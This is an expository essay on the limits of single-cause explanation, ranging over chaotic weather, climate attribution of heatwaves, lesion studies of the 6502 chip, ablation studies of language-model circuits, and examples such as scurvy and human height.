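Park argues that there is no settled answer to whether a small change in a chaotic system causes the outcome that depends on it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" for concepts that have no correct application in some unforeseen cases. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marsh, which happens to be methane. If a member of the tribe later finds acetylene elsewhere and calls it "glug", nothing in the word's past use makes this right or wrong. Park argues that "cause" could likewise mean counterfactual dependence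 alone, or dependence that is also regular enough to predict. The two meanings coincide in ordinary life, so nobody had to choose between them before considering chaotic systems, where an outcome can depend on a small change without that regularity.

Those who think causes must be usable for control can deny that the butterfly's flap caused the tornado. On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would regularly change Y. The flap fails this condition because nobody can produce or prevent tornadoes by controlling butterflies. The relation between flap and tornado also lacks the stability that Woodward values in causal claims, since almost anything can upset it. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would noticeably alter the collisions of two oxygen atoms in a closed container by about the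 56th collision.

Whether an input gives control depends on how precisely someone can set it. A person who can set x to four decimal places can decide which half of the square a point of the baker's map will be in after eleven steps. After 40 steps, the same choice requires setting x to within about one part in a trillion. The control view therefore makes x a cause for some people and some lengths of time but not for others. This is a defect if causation is simply a feature of the system, but we should expect it if, as Park assumes, people have the concept of causation mainly because it helps them act.

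Others may reply that counterfactual dependence is enough. Even this means loosening Lewis's 1973 theory somewhat, because it requires the tornado to be absent from all the closest worlds without the flap, and in our example it occurs in 1 in 10,000 of them. Park answers that the strict rule would make almost every ordinary counterfactual claim false. For example, we say that an ice cube left on the counter would melt, although a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its molecules would make it colder. By the same standard, it is enough that the tornado would very probably not have occurred without the flap.

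Under the loosened theory, the flap is a cause of the tornado, but so is practically everything else that happened in the atmosphere that day. The but-for test already gave a long list of causes for a house fire, but oxygen and matches are causes of house fires in general. Most of the tornado's causes would also be causes of any other rare event weeks later, so we learn nothing about this tornado in particular by naming one of them.

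Tracing the steps in between doesn't show that the butterfly caused the tornado. A large difference in temperature between the ground and the air above explains the tornado well, and cloud cover and warm air from the Gulf of Mexico may explain that difference. Each stage made the next more likely. But the further back we go, the more finely we have to describe the weather for one stage to raise the probability of the next, until only a microscopic description will do. Tornadoes therefore have good causes a few hours or days earlier, and the dispute over "cause" concerns only much longer gaps.

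Park replies to four objections. The first is that the result may depend on how we assign probabilities to the starting states. Park answers that the result holds for any assignment that spreads the probability over a region, however small, and fails only if we put all the probability on one exact state, because the tornado's probability is then either 0 or 1 and the two tests agree. The second is that the situation isn't new, because Lewis had already pictured an event's causes as a tree that branches endlessly into the past, so that any one distant cause matters little. Park answers that each of Lewis's distant causes could still work as a lever if everything else stayed fixed, which the flap cannot. The third is that real weather might not be chaotic, but the argument would then apply to whatever systems are chaotic. The fourth is that the basic equation of quantum mechanics does not produce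 chaos, and Park concedes that nobody knows whether chaos is a fundamental feature of the world.

The longer paper deals with a further gap. Mixing guarantees that regions of states spread out, but the possible flaps form a slice too thin for the theorem to cover when the rest of the atmosphere is held at one exact state. Such a slice may not spread; under the baker's map, for example, a vertical line of points shrinks. Park's evidence that the slice of flaps does spread is a simulation of Lorenz's 1963 model of convection, in which a line of starting points spreads over the whole range of the system's behaviour. This makes the claim plausible for the atmosphere but does not prove it.

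### A debate about noise

A similar dispute took place on the online forum LessWrong. The post *Does butterfly affect?* argues that in the real world a butterfly cannot, in any reasonable sense, cause a hurricane. It proposes constantly adding a little random noise to a chaotic system and comparing the range of outcomes with and without the butterfly's flap. The effect of the flap would usually disappear among the effects of the noise. The post compares this to supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point and freezes as soon as an impurity touches it. If one speck of dust hadn't frozen the water, another would have done so a moment later. The post suggests that blaming the First World War on the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand involves the same mistake.

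Commenters objected that supercooled water isn't chaotic, since any impurity has the same effect on it. One offered a better comparison, adding up many numbers and checking whether the total is odd or even. In terms of the lamp example, the water has OR wiring and the sum has parity wiring. If Europe in 1914 was like supercooled water, another event would have started the war if the assassination hadn't done so first. If it was like the weather, a different event might have led to a very different history. The post's argument fits the first case, and only historical evidence about 1914 can show which case applies.

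The commenters also disputed the test itself. One said that Judea Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions is to remove the butterfly and keep everything else the same, in which case the flap can easily be a cause. The author thought the method compared the flap with everything else that could have happened. The commenter is right about the method, which is the but-for test that Halpern and Pearl start from. The author's comparison is also reasonable, but it measures whether the flap changes the probabilities. The two sides largely agreed about how chaotic systems behave, and each was applying one of Park's two criteria.

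Another commenter objected that "noise" is only a name for effects the modeller can't calculate, so a good enough forecaster could see the flap change the chance of a tornado. That is true in a deterministic world, but the forecaster would also have to track every other wingbeat on Earth. The post's conclusion therefore still holds for anyone with less information.

### How the odds can change

The odds of a tornado depend on the atmosphere's parameters, such as the strength of sunlight and the make-up of the air, and not on the flap of a butterfly's wings. When these parameters change, so do the range of weather that a chaotic atmosphere produces and the frequency of each kind of event.

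The Register (2012) quotes two climate scientists, Dim Coumou and Stefan Rahmstorf, who compare this to rolling a loaded die. They say we can't claim that the loading produced a particular six, and they call the question "ill-posed", but we can say that the loading produces more sixes. If it raises the chance of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, half of all sixes are extra. This is the attributable fraction again, 1 − P₀/P₁, where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of a six without and with the loading.

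"Ill-posed" may be too strong for a deterministic die, since the same throw without the weight would still have landed on a definite face. But removing the weight would change the tumbling so much that the result would be nearly independent of the original one, as the weather would be if the butterfly were removed.

### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In July 2010, western Russia was more than 5 °C warmer than its long-term average for the month. The heat and its effects killed about 55,000 people, and Russia's annual crop production fell by a quarter. An area of high pressure had settled over the region and kept cooler air out for weeks, a pattern that meteorologists call blocking.

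Two research teams soon gave seemingly opposite explanations. Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011), in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, concluded that it was "mainly due to natural internal atmospheric variability". They found no warming trend in the region's July temperatures between 1880 and 2009, with a total change of −0.1 °C. They also ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010. On average, the runs showed nothing like the heatwave, but some produced similar blocking by chance. Forecasts started in early June gave no sign of the blocking. Those started in late June, when it had already begun, roughly doubled its expected duration.

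Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, estimated that local warming had made a new July temperature record in Moscow five times as likely in the previous decade. They put the probability that the 2010 record would not have occurred without warming at about 80% (1 − 1/5). To get the fivefold figure, they split Moscow's temperatures into a slowly changing trend and random variation, then counted the records in 100,000 simulated temperature histories.

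Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, showed that the main conclusions of the two earlier studies were compatible, because Dole's team had studied the size of the heatwave and Rahmstorf and Coumou had studied the chance of a record. Otto's team ran a global model of the atmosphere on volunteers' home computers, 1,600 times under 1960s conditions and 1,200 times under 2000s conditions, and compared how often heat like that of 2010 occurred.

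| Question | Result | Part due to warming |
|---|---|---|
| How much hotter did warming make the heatwave? | A one-in-33-year heatwave was about 1 °C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s | About 1 °C of an anomaly of more than 5 °C |
| How much likelier did warming make it? | Such heat came once in 99 years in the 1960s and once in 33 years in the 2000s | 1 − 33/99, or about 67% of the risk |

A small shift in the average can have this effect because very hot months are rare. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.2 °C. A July 5.1 °C above the average then occurs about once in 100 years. If the average rises by 1 °C, a July that hot occurs about once in 32 years.

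Otto and colleagues called their figures illustrative. Their model was 3 °C too hot in the region, and the results depend on how they corrected it. Their separate analysis of temperature records since 1950 gave much longer intervals, about 250 years with the warming trend and about 1,000 without it. The ratio between the two was similar to the model's.

Otto and colleagues' reconciliation also leaves part of the dispute unresolved. If western Russia had no warming trend in July, as Dole and colleagues found, there would be no reason to think that a trend had raised the risk. Otto and colleagues found a trend by starting in 1950 and comparing the region with global temperatures. In a blog post, *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), Rahmstorf and Coumou defended the trend they had found. They argued that Dole and colleagues' data included a 1.8 °C correction for the city's heat, applied equally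 to every month, although Moscow's extra heat is mostly a winter effect. Satellites, which cover a wide area around the city, showed July warming of 1.4 °C between 1979 and 2009.

Otto and colleagues also suggested stating the 80% figure more clearly, as the share of the current risk that the warming accounts for. Chaos is a good reason to prefer this wording. Without the warming since the 1960s, the weather would have unfolded differently, and the chance of such heat in July 2010 would have been 1 in 99, as it was in the 1960s. The heatwave would therefore have been about 99% likely not to happen. If the warming had happened but one butterfly, decades earlier, had not flapped its wings, the weather would also have unfolded differently, but with the odds of the 2000s. The heatwave would then have been about 97% likely not to happen. The but-for test therefore barely distinguishes the warming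 from the butterfly, even though only the warming tripled the risk.

### Reporting both answers

Some recent studies report both size and probability. World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, studied the heatwave that hit Europe in June 2026. According to B360 Nepal's *Climate change to blame for intensity of Europe heatwave*, the group estimated that a similar heatwave in June 1976 would have been 3.5 °C cooler by day, and that the 2026 temperatures would have been "virtually impossible" then. ClimaMeter (2026), another project that studies climate change's role in extreme weather, cites the group's finding that such hot nights had become more than a hundred times as likely since 2003, which means that warming since then accounts for more than 99% of their risk.

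The difficulty with the loaded die almost disappears when the earlier probability is close to zero. A fair die can roll a six, so any particular six might have come up anyway, but hardly any sequence of weather in 1976 could have produced the heat of June 2026. The warming therefore passes both tests, as a struck match does. This conclusion depends on an accurate estimate of the earlier probability, and the probabilities of very rare events are the hardest to estimate from a short record.

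A cause's effect on an event's size can differ greatly from its effect on the event's probability. ClimaMeter found that climate change made the European drought of summer 2026 roughly three times as likely, and so accounted for about two-thirds of the risk. The same study attributed only 10% of the damage to climate change.

Researchers can also study how a single event might have developed. *The 2023 North Atlantic marine heatwave* uses a climate model to simulate what could have followed from ocean and air conditions like those that preceded the real event. Some of the simulated heatwaves were far more intense and lasted much longer than any on record. The paper also uses a separate set of simulations, which did not start from the conditions of 2023, to estimate how often such extremes will occur as the world warms.

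## Single-cause tests on machines whose workings are fully known

Experimenters can inspect every part of a computer chip or a trained neural network, change any part, and run the same machine again from the same starting state. Climate scientists can't rerun the real atmosphere, so they have to estimate what July 2010 would have been like without global warming. If a test for causes gives misleading results on a chip or a neural network, missing data can't be the reason.

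### A chip that runs three games

The MOS 6502 is a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. The Visual6502 team photographed the 6502's silicon under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and wrote a simulator that computes the state of every one. Each transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. The transistors control one another, and the chip has a memory.

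Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a simulated microprocessor to test methods that neuroscientists apply to brains. One method is lesioning, which means damaging a part and seeing which abilities disappear. The researchers treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and recorded whether each game still drew its first frame.

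| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Anyone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors", a kind of finding that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Each transistor belongs to a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding binary digits, and a game is a list of instructions that uses those circuits. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the transistor presumably belongs to a circuit that the other two games don't need before their first frame, though a fourth game might.

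The but-for claim is still true, because Donkey Kong starts with that transistor working and doesn't start without it. But it is a mistake to infer from a few runs what the transistor is for. The program is also an input to the chip, so the effect of disabling a transistor depends on which program is running.

The counts also depend on how Jonas and Kording defined removal and failure. They removed a transistor by forcing it on, which changes nothing if it would have been on anyway, so forcing transistors off could give a different list. Their test would also miss a transistor that matters only once play begins.

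Jonas and Kording could judge the result because engineering students learn what a good explanation of a processor looks like. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, uses an arithmetic unit to change the numbers in its registers (small stores inside the chip), and repeats. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, the adders of logic gates, and the gates of transistors. The lesion counts don't reveal this organisation. Jonas and Kording think lesions would be more informative if the experimenter also controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation.

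Disturbing one transistor at a time can still show which parts affect which others. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) did this on the same chip and compared the other transistors' behaviour with an undisturbed run. Over a short stretch of 128 half-cycles of the chip's clock, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had a causal link. Knowing these links is useful, but explaining Donkey Kong would also require describing what the connected parts compute together.

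### What the critics disputed

The study divided neuroscientists. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at a workshop told Jonas that they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between chip and brain "provocative, but misleading". He argued that a chip can run any program, while in the brain "the software is the hardware" and rewires itself with every new experience. The brain also has many redundant circuits that can take over when others fail. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory sided with Jonas and Kording, saying that neuroscientists can link functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

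Sejnowski's points are good reasons not to infer much about brains from a chip, and Jonas and Kording give a similar warning. But Sejnowski's points don't make "Donkey Kong transistor" a better description of the chip. Redundancy also makes single lesions harder to interpret, because a lesion may have no visible effect if another circuit takes over the lesioned circuit's function. Trained neural networks have this kind of redundancy, and experimenters can inspect every part of them.

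### Replacing one part of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that control how strongly each neuron affects the next, and the weights then stay fixed. A language model is a neural network that gives a score to every possible next word. A program may pick randomly among the high-scoring words, but calculating the scores involves no randomness.

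To test a component, researchers usually measure how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one, before and after replacing the component's output. In an example from Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), the model should follow "The manager" with "is" rather than "are". The researcher runs the model on "The managers", saves one component's output, and inserts it into the run on "The manager". If the score for "are" rises relative to the score for "is", the component helps the model choose between singular and plural. Other researchers set the component's output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on an unrelated text.

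Setting a neuron to zero and giving it its value from another input can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons in a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting all twelve to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied from question to question. The model relies on these neurons, but they don't explain why it answered "Paris" rather than "Stockholm".

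### Causes that a single removal misses

Mueller pointed out that testing components one at a time misses causes that are each sufficient alone. Suppose either of two neurons can drive a third close to its maximum. If both are active, removing one barely changes the third, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Mueller expected this to be common because engineers can delete much of a trained network with little loss of performance. But Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated such overdetermination in a large language model, and that effects in networks more often add up, in which case removing any one cause changes the result.

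Researchers had already found preemption, most famously in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, are mainly responsible for producing the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces Mary's lead over John by only about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

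A test on the intact model underrates the main heads because other heads compensate for them. It also underrates the backup heads because they do little while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove that testing each part in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that never does anything.

It is natural to describe a backup as a spare part that switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already active. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict, and some later components pushed against it. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the main neurons' signal, this opposition shrank and finally turned into support. One component in the Qwen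 model went from −5.7 to +8.7. For each component, the relation was close to a straight line:

contribution to the verdict = own part + γ × λ

λ is the strength of the main signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict, and −1 when the signal has the value it would have for the opposite statement. Each component has a fixed slope γ. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the main signal less when that signal is weakened. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that zeroing or averaging a component is a "dose" of unknown size, because its position on the λ scale depends on the data. A single removal can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the signal.

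The two accounts may both be right, but about different components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten attention heads one after another from a model called Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, while another group of heads, which had suppressed the output from the start, lost almost all of that effect.

### Dependence that doesn't pass along a chain

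The other problem Mueller raises is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, neuron A may strongly affect neuron B, and B may strongly affect the answer, while A has almost no effect on the answer because it also triggers something that cancels B's influence.

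Halpern gives conditions that guarantee dependence passes along a chain from A to B to C. Each value of B must result from some value of A, and every path from A to C must go through B. Mueller thinks neural networks rarely meet these conditions, because many neurons feed into B and many paths go around it.

Researchers who trace a model's answer back through its components lose intermediate steps if they keep only the components whose removal changes the answer, but keeping every component that affects another makes the explanation too large to read. Mueller gives an example of lost steps in Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues a numbered list from 3 to 4. Earlier researchers had traced the "4" to a component that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their diagram showed nothing leading to that component.

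Mueller applied the same method again, this time to explain the activity of that component. The result was a chain in which early components detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and still later ones detect increasing sequences. The same method applied to the same network identified different causes when the effect to be explained changed.

### Several explanations of one behaviour

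Mueller's paper raised the possibility that tests were missing causes. Later work has also found that more than one explanation can pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits, or parts of a network, reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also fitted the same network.

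Studies of larger models disagree about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits made of different parts carry out the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, choosing between them may be as harmless as choosing which 51 of 101 unanimous votes to list. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that equally defensible analysis choices led to different circuits that were not interchangeable. In that case, a researcher who reports one of them as the explanation leaves out something another reasonable analyst would have found.

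Yavuz tested every subset of a small group of neurons to see how many of them an explanation needs. He started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, which used a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Removing 18 neurons from a large model made it answer "Simba" instead. The probability of "Scar" fell to 24%, compared with 91% after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers.

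Yavuz tested models on two-step questions, such as finding the main character of *The Lion King* and then that character's enemy. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and tried all 4,096 subsets, setting the neurons in each subset to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This showed which changes made the model prefer the first-step answer. The results don't test Goodfire's 18 neurons directly, because Yavuz used smaller models and other neurons.

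| Model | Questions tested | Reversed by changing all twelve neurons | Reversed by either of two groups with no neuron in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Changing four neurons was enough to reverse the answer to the *Lion King* question in the Qwen model, compared with eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For 17 of the 28 questions whose answers the twelve neurons could reverse, either of two groups with no neurons in common could reverse the answer alone. Both groups pass the but-for test because changing either one would have changed the answer, so they resemble the switches of an AND lamp more than those of an OR lamp.

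The neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their individual effects, and few pairs interacted noticeably. Separate groups can still each be enough to change an answer, as in the example of the overdrawn bank account, because an answer changes when the total effect exceeds the right answer's lead. When the lead is small, many different groups can exceed it. In line with this, separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small lead and only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test. Some of the effect was general disruption, because inserting values from an unrelated question also reduced the lead substantially.

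### Removing several parts at once

If single removals miss causes that act together, the obvious remedy is to remove several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tried this in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, partly in response to Jonas and Kording. Their network had only 19 neurons and played Space Invaders, scoring 337 on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. When they removed connections one at a time, the most important appeared to be a loop from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet removing neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections, including the loop, did not harm performance.

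| What they removed | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| the loop from neuron 0 to itself | severe damage |
| one input's connection to neuron 0 | almost none |
| both of these connections | play recovers |
| neuron 0 with all its connections | almost none |

All four results follow from how the network controls neuron 0, which stands for the choice to do nothing. One input keeps exciting this neuron, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, the network chooses to do nothing too often, and the player stays still while the aliens shoot. Without the exciting input, the loop has little to suppress, so it no longer matters. Neuroscientists call a similar pattern in animals the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion reverses the harm from the first.

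Fakhar and Hilgetag then calculated each part's Shapley value, its average contribution over many orders of removal. The loop and neuron 0 ranked highest. The input's connection to neuron 0 received a large negative value, although removing it alone made almost no difference. The method identified the important pair, including a part that single removals had missed, but it didn't show how the pair worked. The researchers had to examine the neurons' activity to learn that. A high Shapley value also doesn't mean that the intact network needs the part, because the value averages over many damaged networks. For example, the intact network can lose the top-ranked neuron without harm.

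Even 19 neurons have 524,288 subsets, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders. To measure interactions between pairs of connections, they had to cut the sample to 100 orders.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by asking a narrower question. They first remove a group of components already known to matter, then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining component grows. The number of runs per prompt on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, compares as follows.

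| Test | Runs |
|---|---|
| Remove each head alone | 144 |
| Gong and colleagues' method, with three main heads already known | 284 |
| Remove every pair of heads | 10,296 |
| Remove every subset of heads | 2.2 × 10⁴³ |

The method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing heads one at a time. Starting from the wrong three heads, chosen to do similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%, which is worse than guessing. The method can therefore find a cause's backups only after someone has identified the cause. It also adds together all the interactions between a backup and the removed group, so it can't show which of the main heads the backup stands in for.

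### Exact prediction without a single cause

These difficulties don't limit prediction. Anyone with the chip's wiring and a game's code can use the simulator to find out what disabling any transistor will do. The same is true of a neural network, apart from small rounding differences. When Yavuz repeated some interventions with the calculations grouped differently, the right answer's lead changed by up to 0.5, which matters when the lead is small. Sometimes a short rule can replace the simulation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each component's results at three strengths of the main signal, and the lines predicted the results at two new strengths with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

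Knowing every part of a machine gives an exact answer to each "what if?" question but doesn't single out one part as the cause. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that researchers could be pragmatic and accept any explanation that lets them predict or control a system. Two different circuits could then both be good explanations of the same answer. "The Donkey Kong transistor" would still be a poor explanation, because it leads to a wrong prediction when another game needs the same adder.

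## When naming one cause is justified

Unlike "the Donkey Kong transistor", many single-cause explanations lead to correct predictions. A doctor who attributes a sailor's bleeding gums to a lack of vitamin C can predict that oranges or tablets will cure them, and that others on the same diet will fall ill too. The strongest argument for naming one cause is that explanations like this are common and reliable. The lamp, with its interchangeable switches, may therefore be a special case, and some causes may have features that justify naming them.

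### What makes a cause worth naming

One such feature is stability, meaning that the effect would still follow the cause if the background changed. Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) compares two ways for a bottle to break. In one, Suzy hits it with a rock. The same throw would have broken the bottle a moment later, ten feet to the right or in a light breeze. In the other, Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, and he throws. The shattering depends on the scratch, but without Billy or his promise the scratch would have done nothing. Woodward argues that this is why "the bottle broke because Suzy scratched her nose" sounds odd until someone explains the steps in between.

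Woodward thinks people care mainly about whether the effect would follow the cause in other circumstances, and less about whether it would fail to occur without the cause. For switch 1 on the three-switch lamp, we can count how many of the four possible settings of switches 2 and 3 meet each condition.

| Wiring | Settings in which the lamp is lit if switch 1 is up | Settings in which it is dark if switch 1 is down |
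|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| AND | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Parity | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Majority | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A raised switch is the most stable cause of light on the OR lamp and the least stable on the AND lamp. When all three switches are up, the but-for test gives the opposite result, because every AND switch passes and no OR switch does. Stability therefore can't replace the but-for test. Counting circumstances is also a crude way to measure stability, because Woodward gives more weight to circumstances that are close to the actual ones or that matter to us.

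Another feature is specificity, which Woodward used in two senses in a 2010 paper on causation in biology. In one sense, a radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what we hear than its on/off switch, because each position of the dial can bring in a different station. In the other, a cause is specific if it has only one kind of effect and that effect has no other kind of cause.

The cause also has to be described at the right level of detail. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, who pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was scarlet" is too narrow, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "because it was coloured" is too broad, since she would have ignored a blue one. Yablo called "because it was red" proportional to the effect. Proportionality alone is not enough, however. If Sophie also pecks when someone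 tickles her chin, "because it was red or someone tickled her" fits her pecking more exactly, but it is a worse explanation.

Redness works as a cause only because Sophie treats all its shades alike. In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward argue that causal reasoning similarly depends on many systems having large-scale behaviour that hardly varies with the fine detail. The pressure in a tyre, for example, depends on the temperature, the volume and the amount of air, not on which molecule is where. Temperature is a coarse variable that lumps together a vast number of microscopic arrangements, yet we can still know what warming the tyre will do. In a shorter essay, *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* (2026), they warn that causal concepts may be poor guides in a world without such features. "The butterfly flapped" is too coarse a description to be a good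 guide to the weather, because different flaps lead to different weather.

Coarse variables can also fail in less exotic systems. In 2004 the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed total cholesterol, which includes LDL and HDL. A diet that raises the total by raising LDL may affect the heart quite differently from one that raises HDL by the same amount. So we can't say what raising total cholesterol does without specifying how it is raised.

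### Vitamin C and scurvy

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on twelve sailors with scurvy, giving each remedy to two men. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered much faster than the others. Chemists identified the substance responsible, vitamin C, in the early 1930s. The body needs it to make stable collagen, the protein that holds tissues together.

The dependence of scurvy on a lack of vitamin C is very stable. The disease has followed the deficiency on ships, in prisons and in besieged cities. In a Sheffield experiment in the 1940s, volunteers ate a diet with almost no vitamin C. Those who received no supplement developed scurvy within months, while 10 milligrams a day was enough to protect the others.

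Scurvy requires both a diet with too little vitamin C and a defective gene. Most other mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans have lost the use of a gene needed to make it. Phenylketonuria also requires both a defective gene and a diet containing phenylalanine, which is found in ordinary food. Doctors blame the diet for scurvy and the gene for phenylketonuria because those are the factors that separate sick people from healthy ones. All humans share the vitamin C defect, and nearly everyone eats phenylalanine.

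Vitamin C deficiency is a specific cause of scurvy in one sense, because no other shortage produces the disease. This is now partly true by definition, since doctors use the word "scurvy" for the disease of vitamin C deficiency, but it was a discovery for Lind, who recognised scurvy by its symptoms. The cause is less specific in the radio-dial sense. Once someone gets enough vitamin C to prevent scurvy, getting more gives no further protection against it, so the vitamin acts more like a switch than a dial.

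Proportionality had practical consequences for preventing scurvy. "Bad food" is too broad a cause, since sailors could eat plenty of biscuit and salt beef and still fall ill, and "no lemons" is too narrow, since potatoes, cabbage and fresh meat also protect. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, believing that acid prevented the disease. Lime juice is just as sour but contains much less vitamin C, and it protected sailors poorly.

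The amount of vitamin C in the body is also a good coarse variable. The molecule is the same whether it comes from a lemon, a potato or a tablet, so a doctor can raise the amount in any of these ways and expect the same recovery.

### A trait with thousands of causes

Human height fails most of these tests. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues analysed data from 5.4 million people and found about 12,000 common genetic variants linked to height. Together these variants account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Even the variants with the largest known effects add only about 0.4 cm per copy. If a woman is 14 cm taller than average, two copies of such a variant explain less than 1 cm of the difference.

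No single variant is a proportional cause of her being tall, because almost any one of them could be different and she would still be tall. Many of the variants are not specific, since they also affect other traits. The statistical links between the variants and height are only moderately stable. The same variants account for just 10% to 20% of the variation in height in people of other ancestries, partly because many are only markers that tend to be inherited alongside the variants that affect height.

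Geneticists can add the variants up into a single score, a coarse variable and a useful predictor. But the score has the same problem as total cholesterol. Two people can have the same score with very different genes, and raising it by changing one set of variants could have different side effects from changing another.

There is no single cause to name here because none of these variants has a large effect. Interaction isn't the problem, since their effects mostly add.

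Even height can have a single cause worth naming. A mutation in one gene, FGFR3, causes achondroplasia, a common form of dwarfism in which adults are typically about 130 cm tall. The mutation explains why one of these adults is 130 cm tall rather than 170, but not why they are 130 cm rather than 133.

### Do a few causes usually do most of the work?

*The Epsilon Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most outcomes, unlike height, have one or a few dominant causes. In its main example, programmers make the first of a slow program's three steps ten times faster, and the total running time falls from 100 seconds to 99.7. They could defend the change by saying that it helps a little, or that many small gains add up. This reasoning ignores what the same effort could have achieved elsewhere, and the post calls it the epsilon fallacy, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

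Suppose the second step takes 95 of the 100 seconds. If a step takes up a fraction p of the running time and someone makes it s times faster, the new time as a fraction of the old is

1 − p + p/s

If the second of three steps takes 95 of a process's 100 seconds, doubling its speed cuts the total to 52.5 seconds, while making the other two steps instantaneous cuts it only to 95. The post argues that most of the world works like this and cites the 80/20 rule, a rough observation that 20% of causes often produce 80% of the effects. Many small independent causes tend to add up to a bell curve, so the post suggests that a bell curve is a sign of an exception.

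Past fixes can also leave a system without one dominant cause. If three steps take 95, 3 and 2 seconds and someone makes the slowest one fifty times faster, they then take 1.9, 3 and 2 seconds, and the largest accounts for only 43% of the running time. One commenter therefore recommends the 80/20 rule as a guide to systems that nobody has optimised yet.

Another commenter treats the rule only as a hypothesis, because it is easy to remember the cases that fit and overlook the rest. This is the better policy, and the post's closing advice, to time every part of a program before trying to speed it up, partly supports it. Programmers who skip this step often find later that 98% of the time was spent in a section they never thought to check. A general belief that a dominant cause exists won't help them much if they can't guess what it is in their own code.

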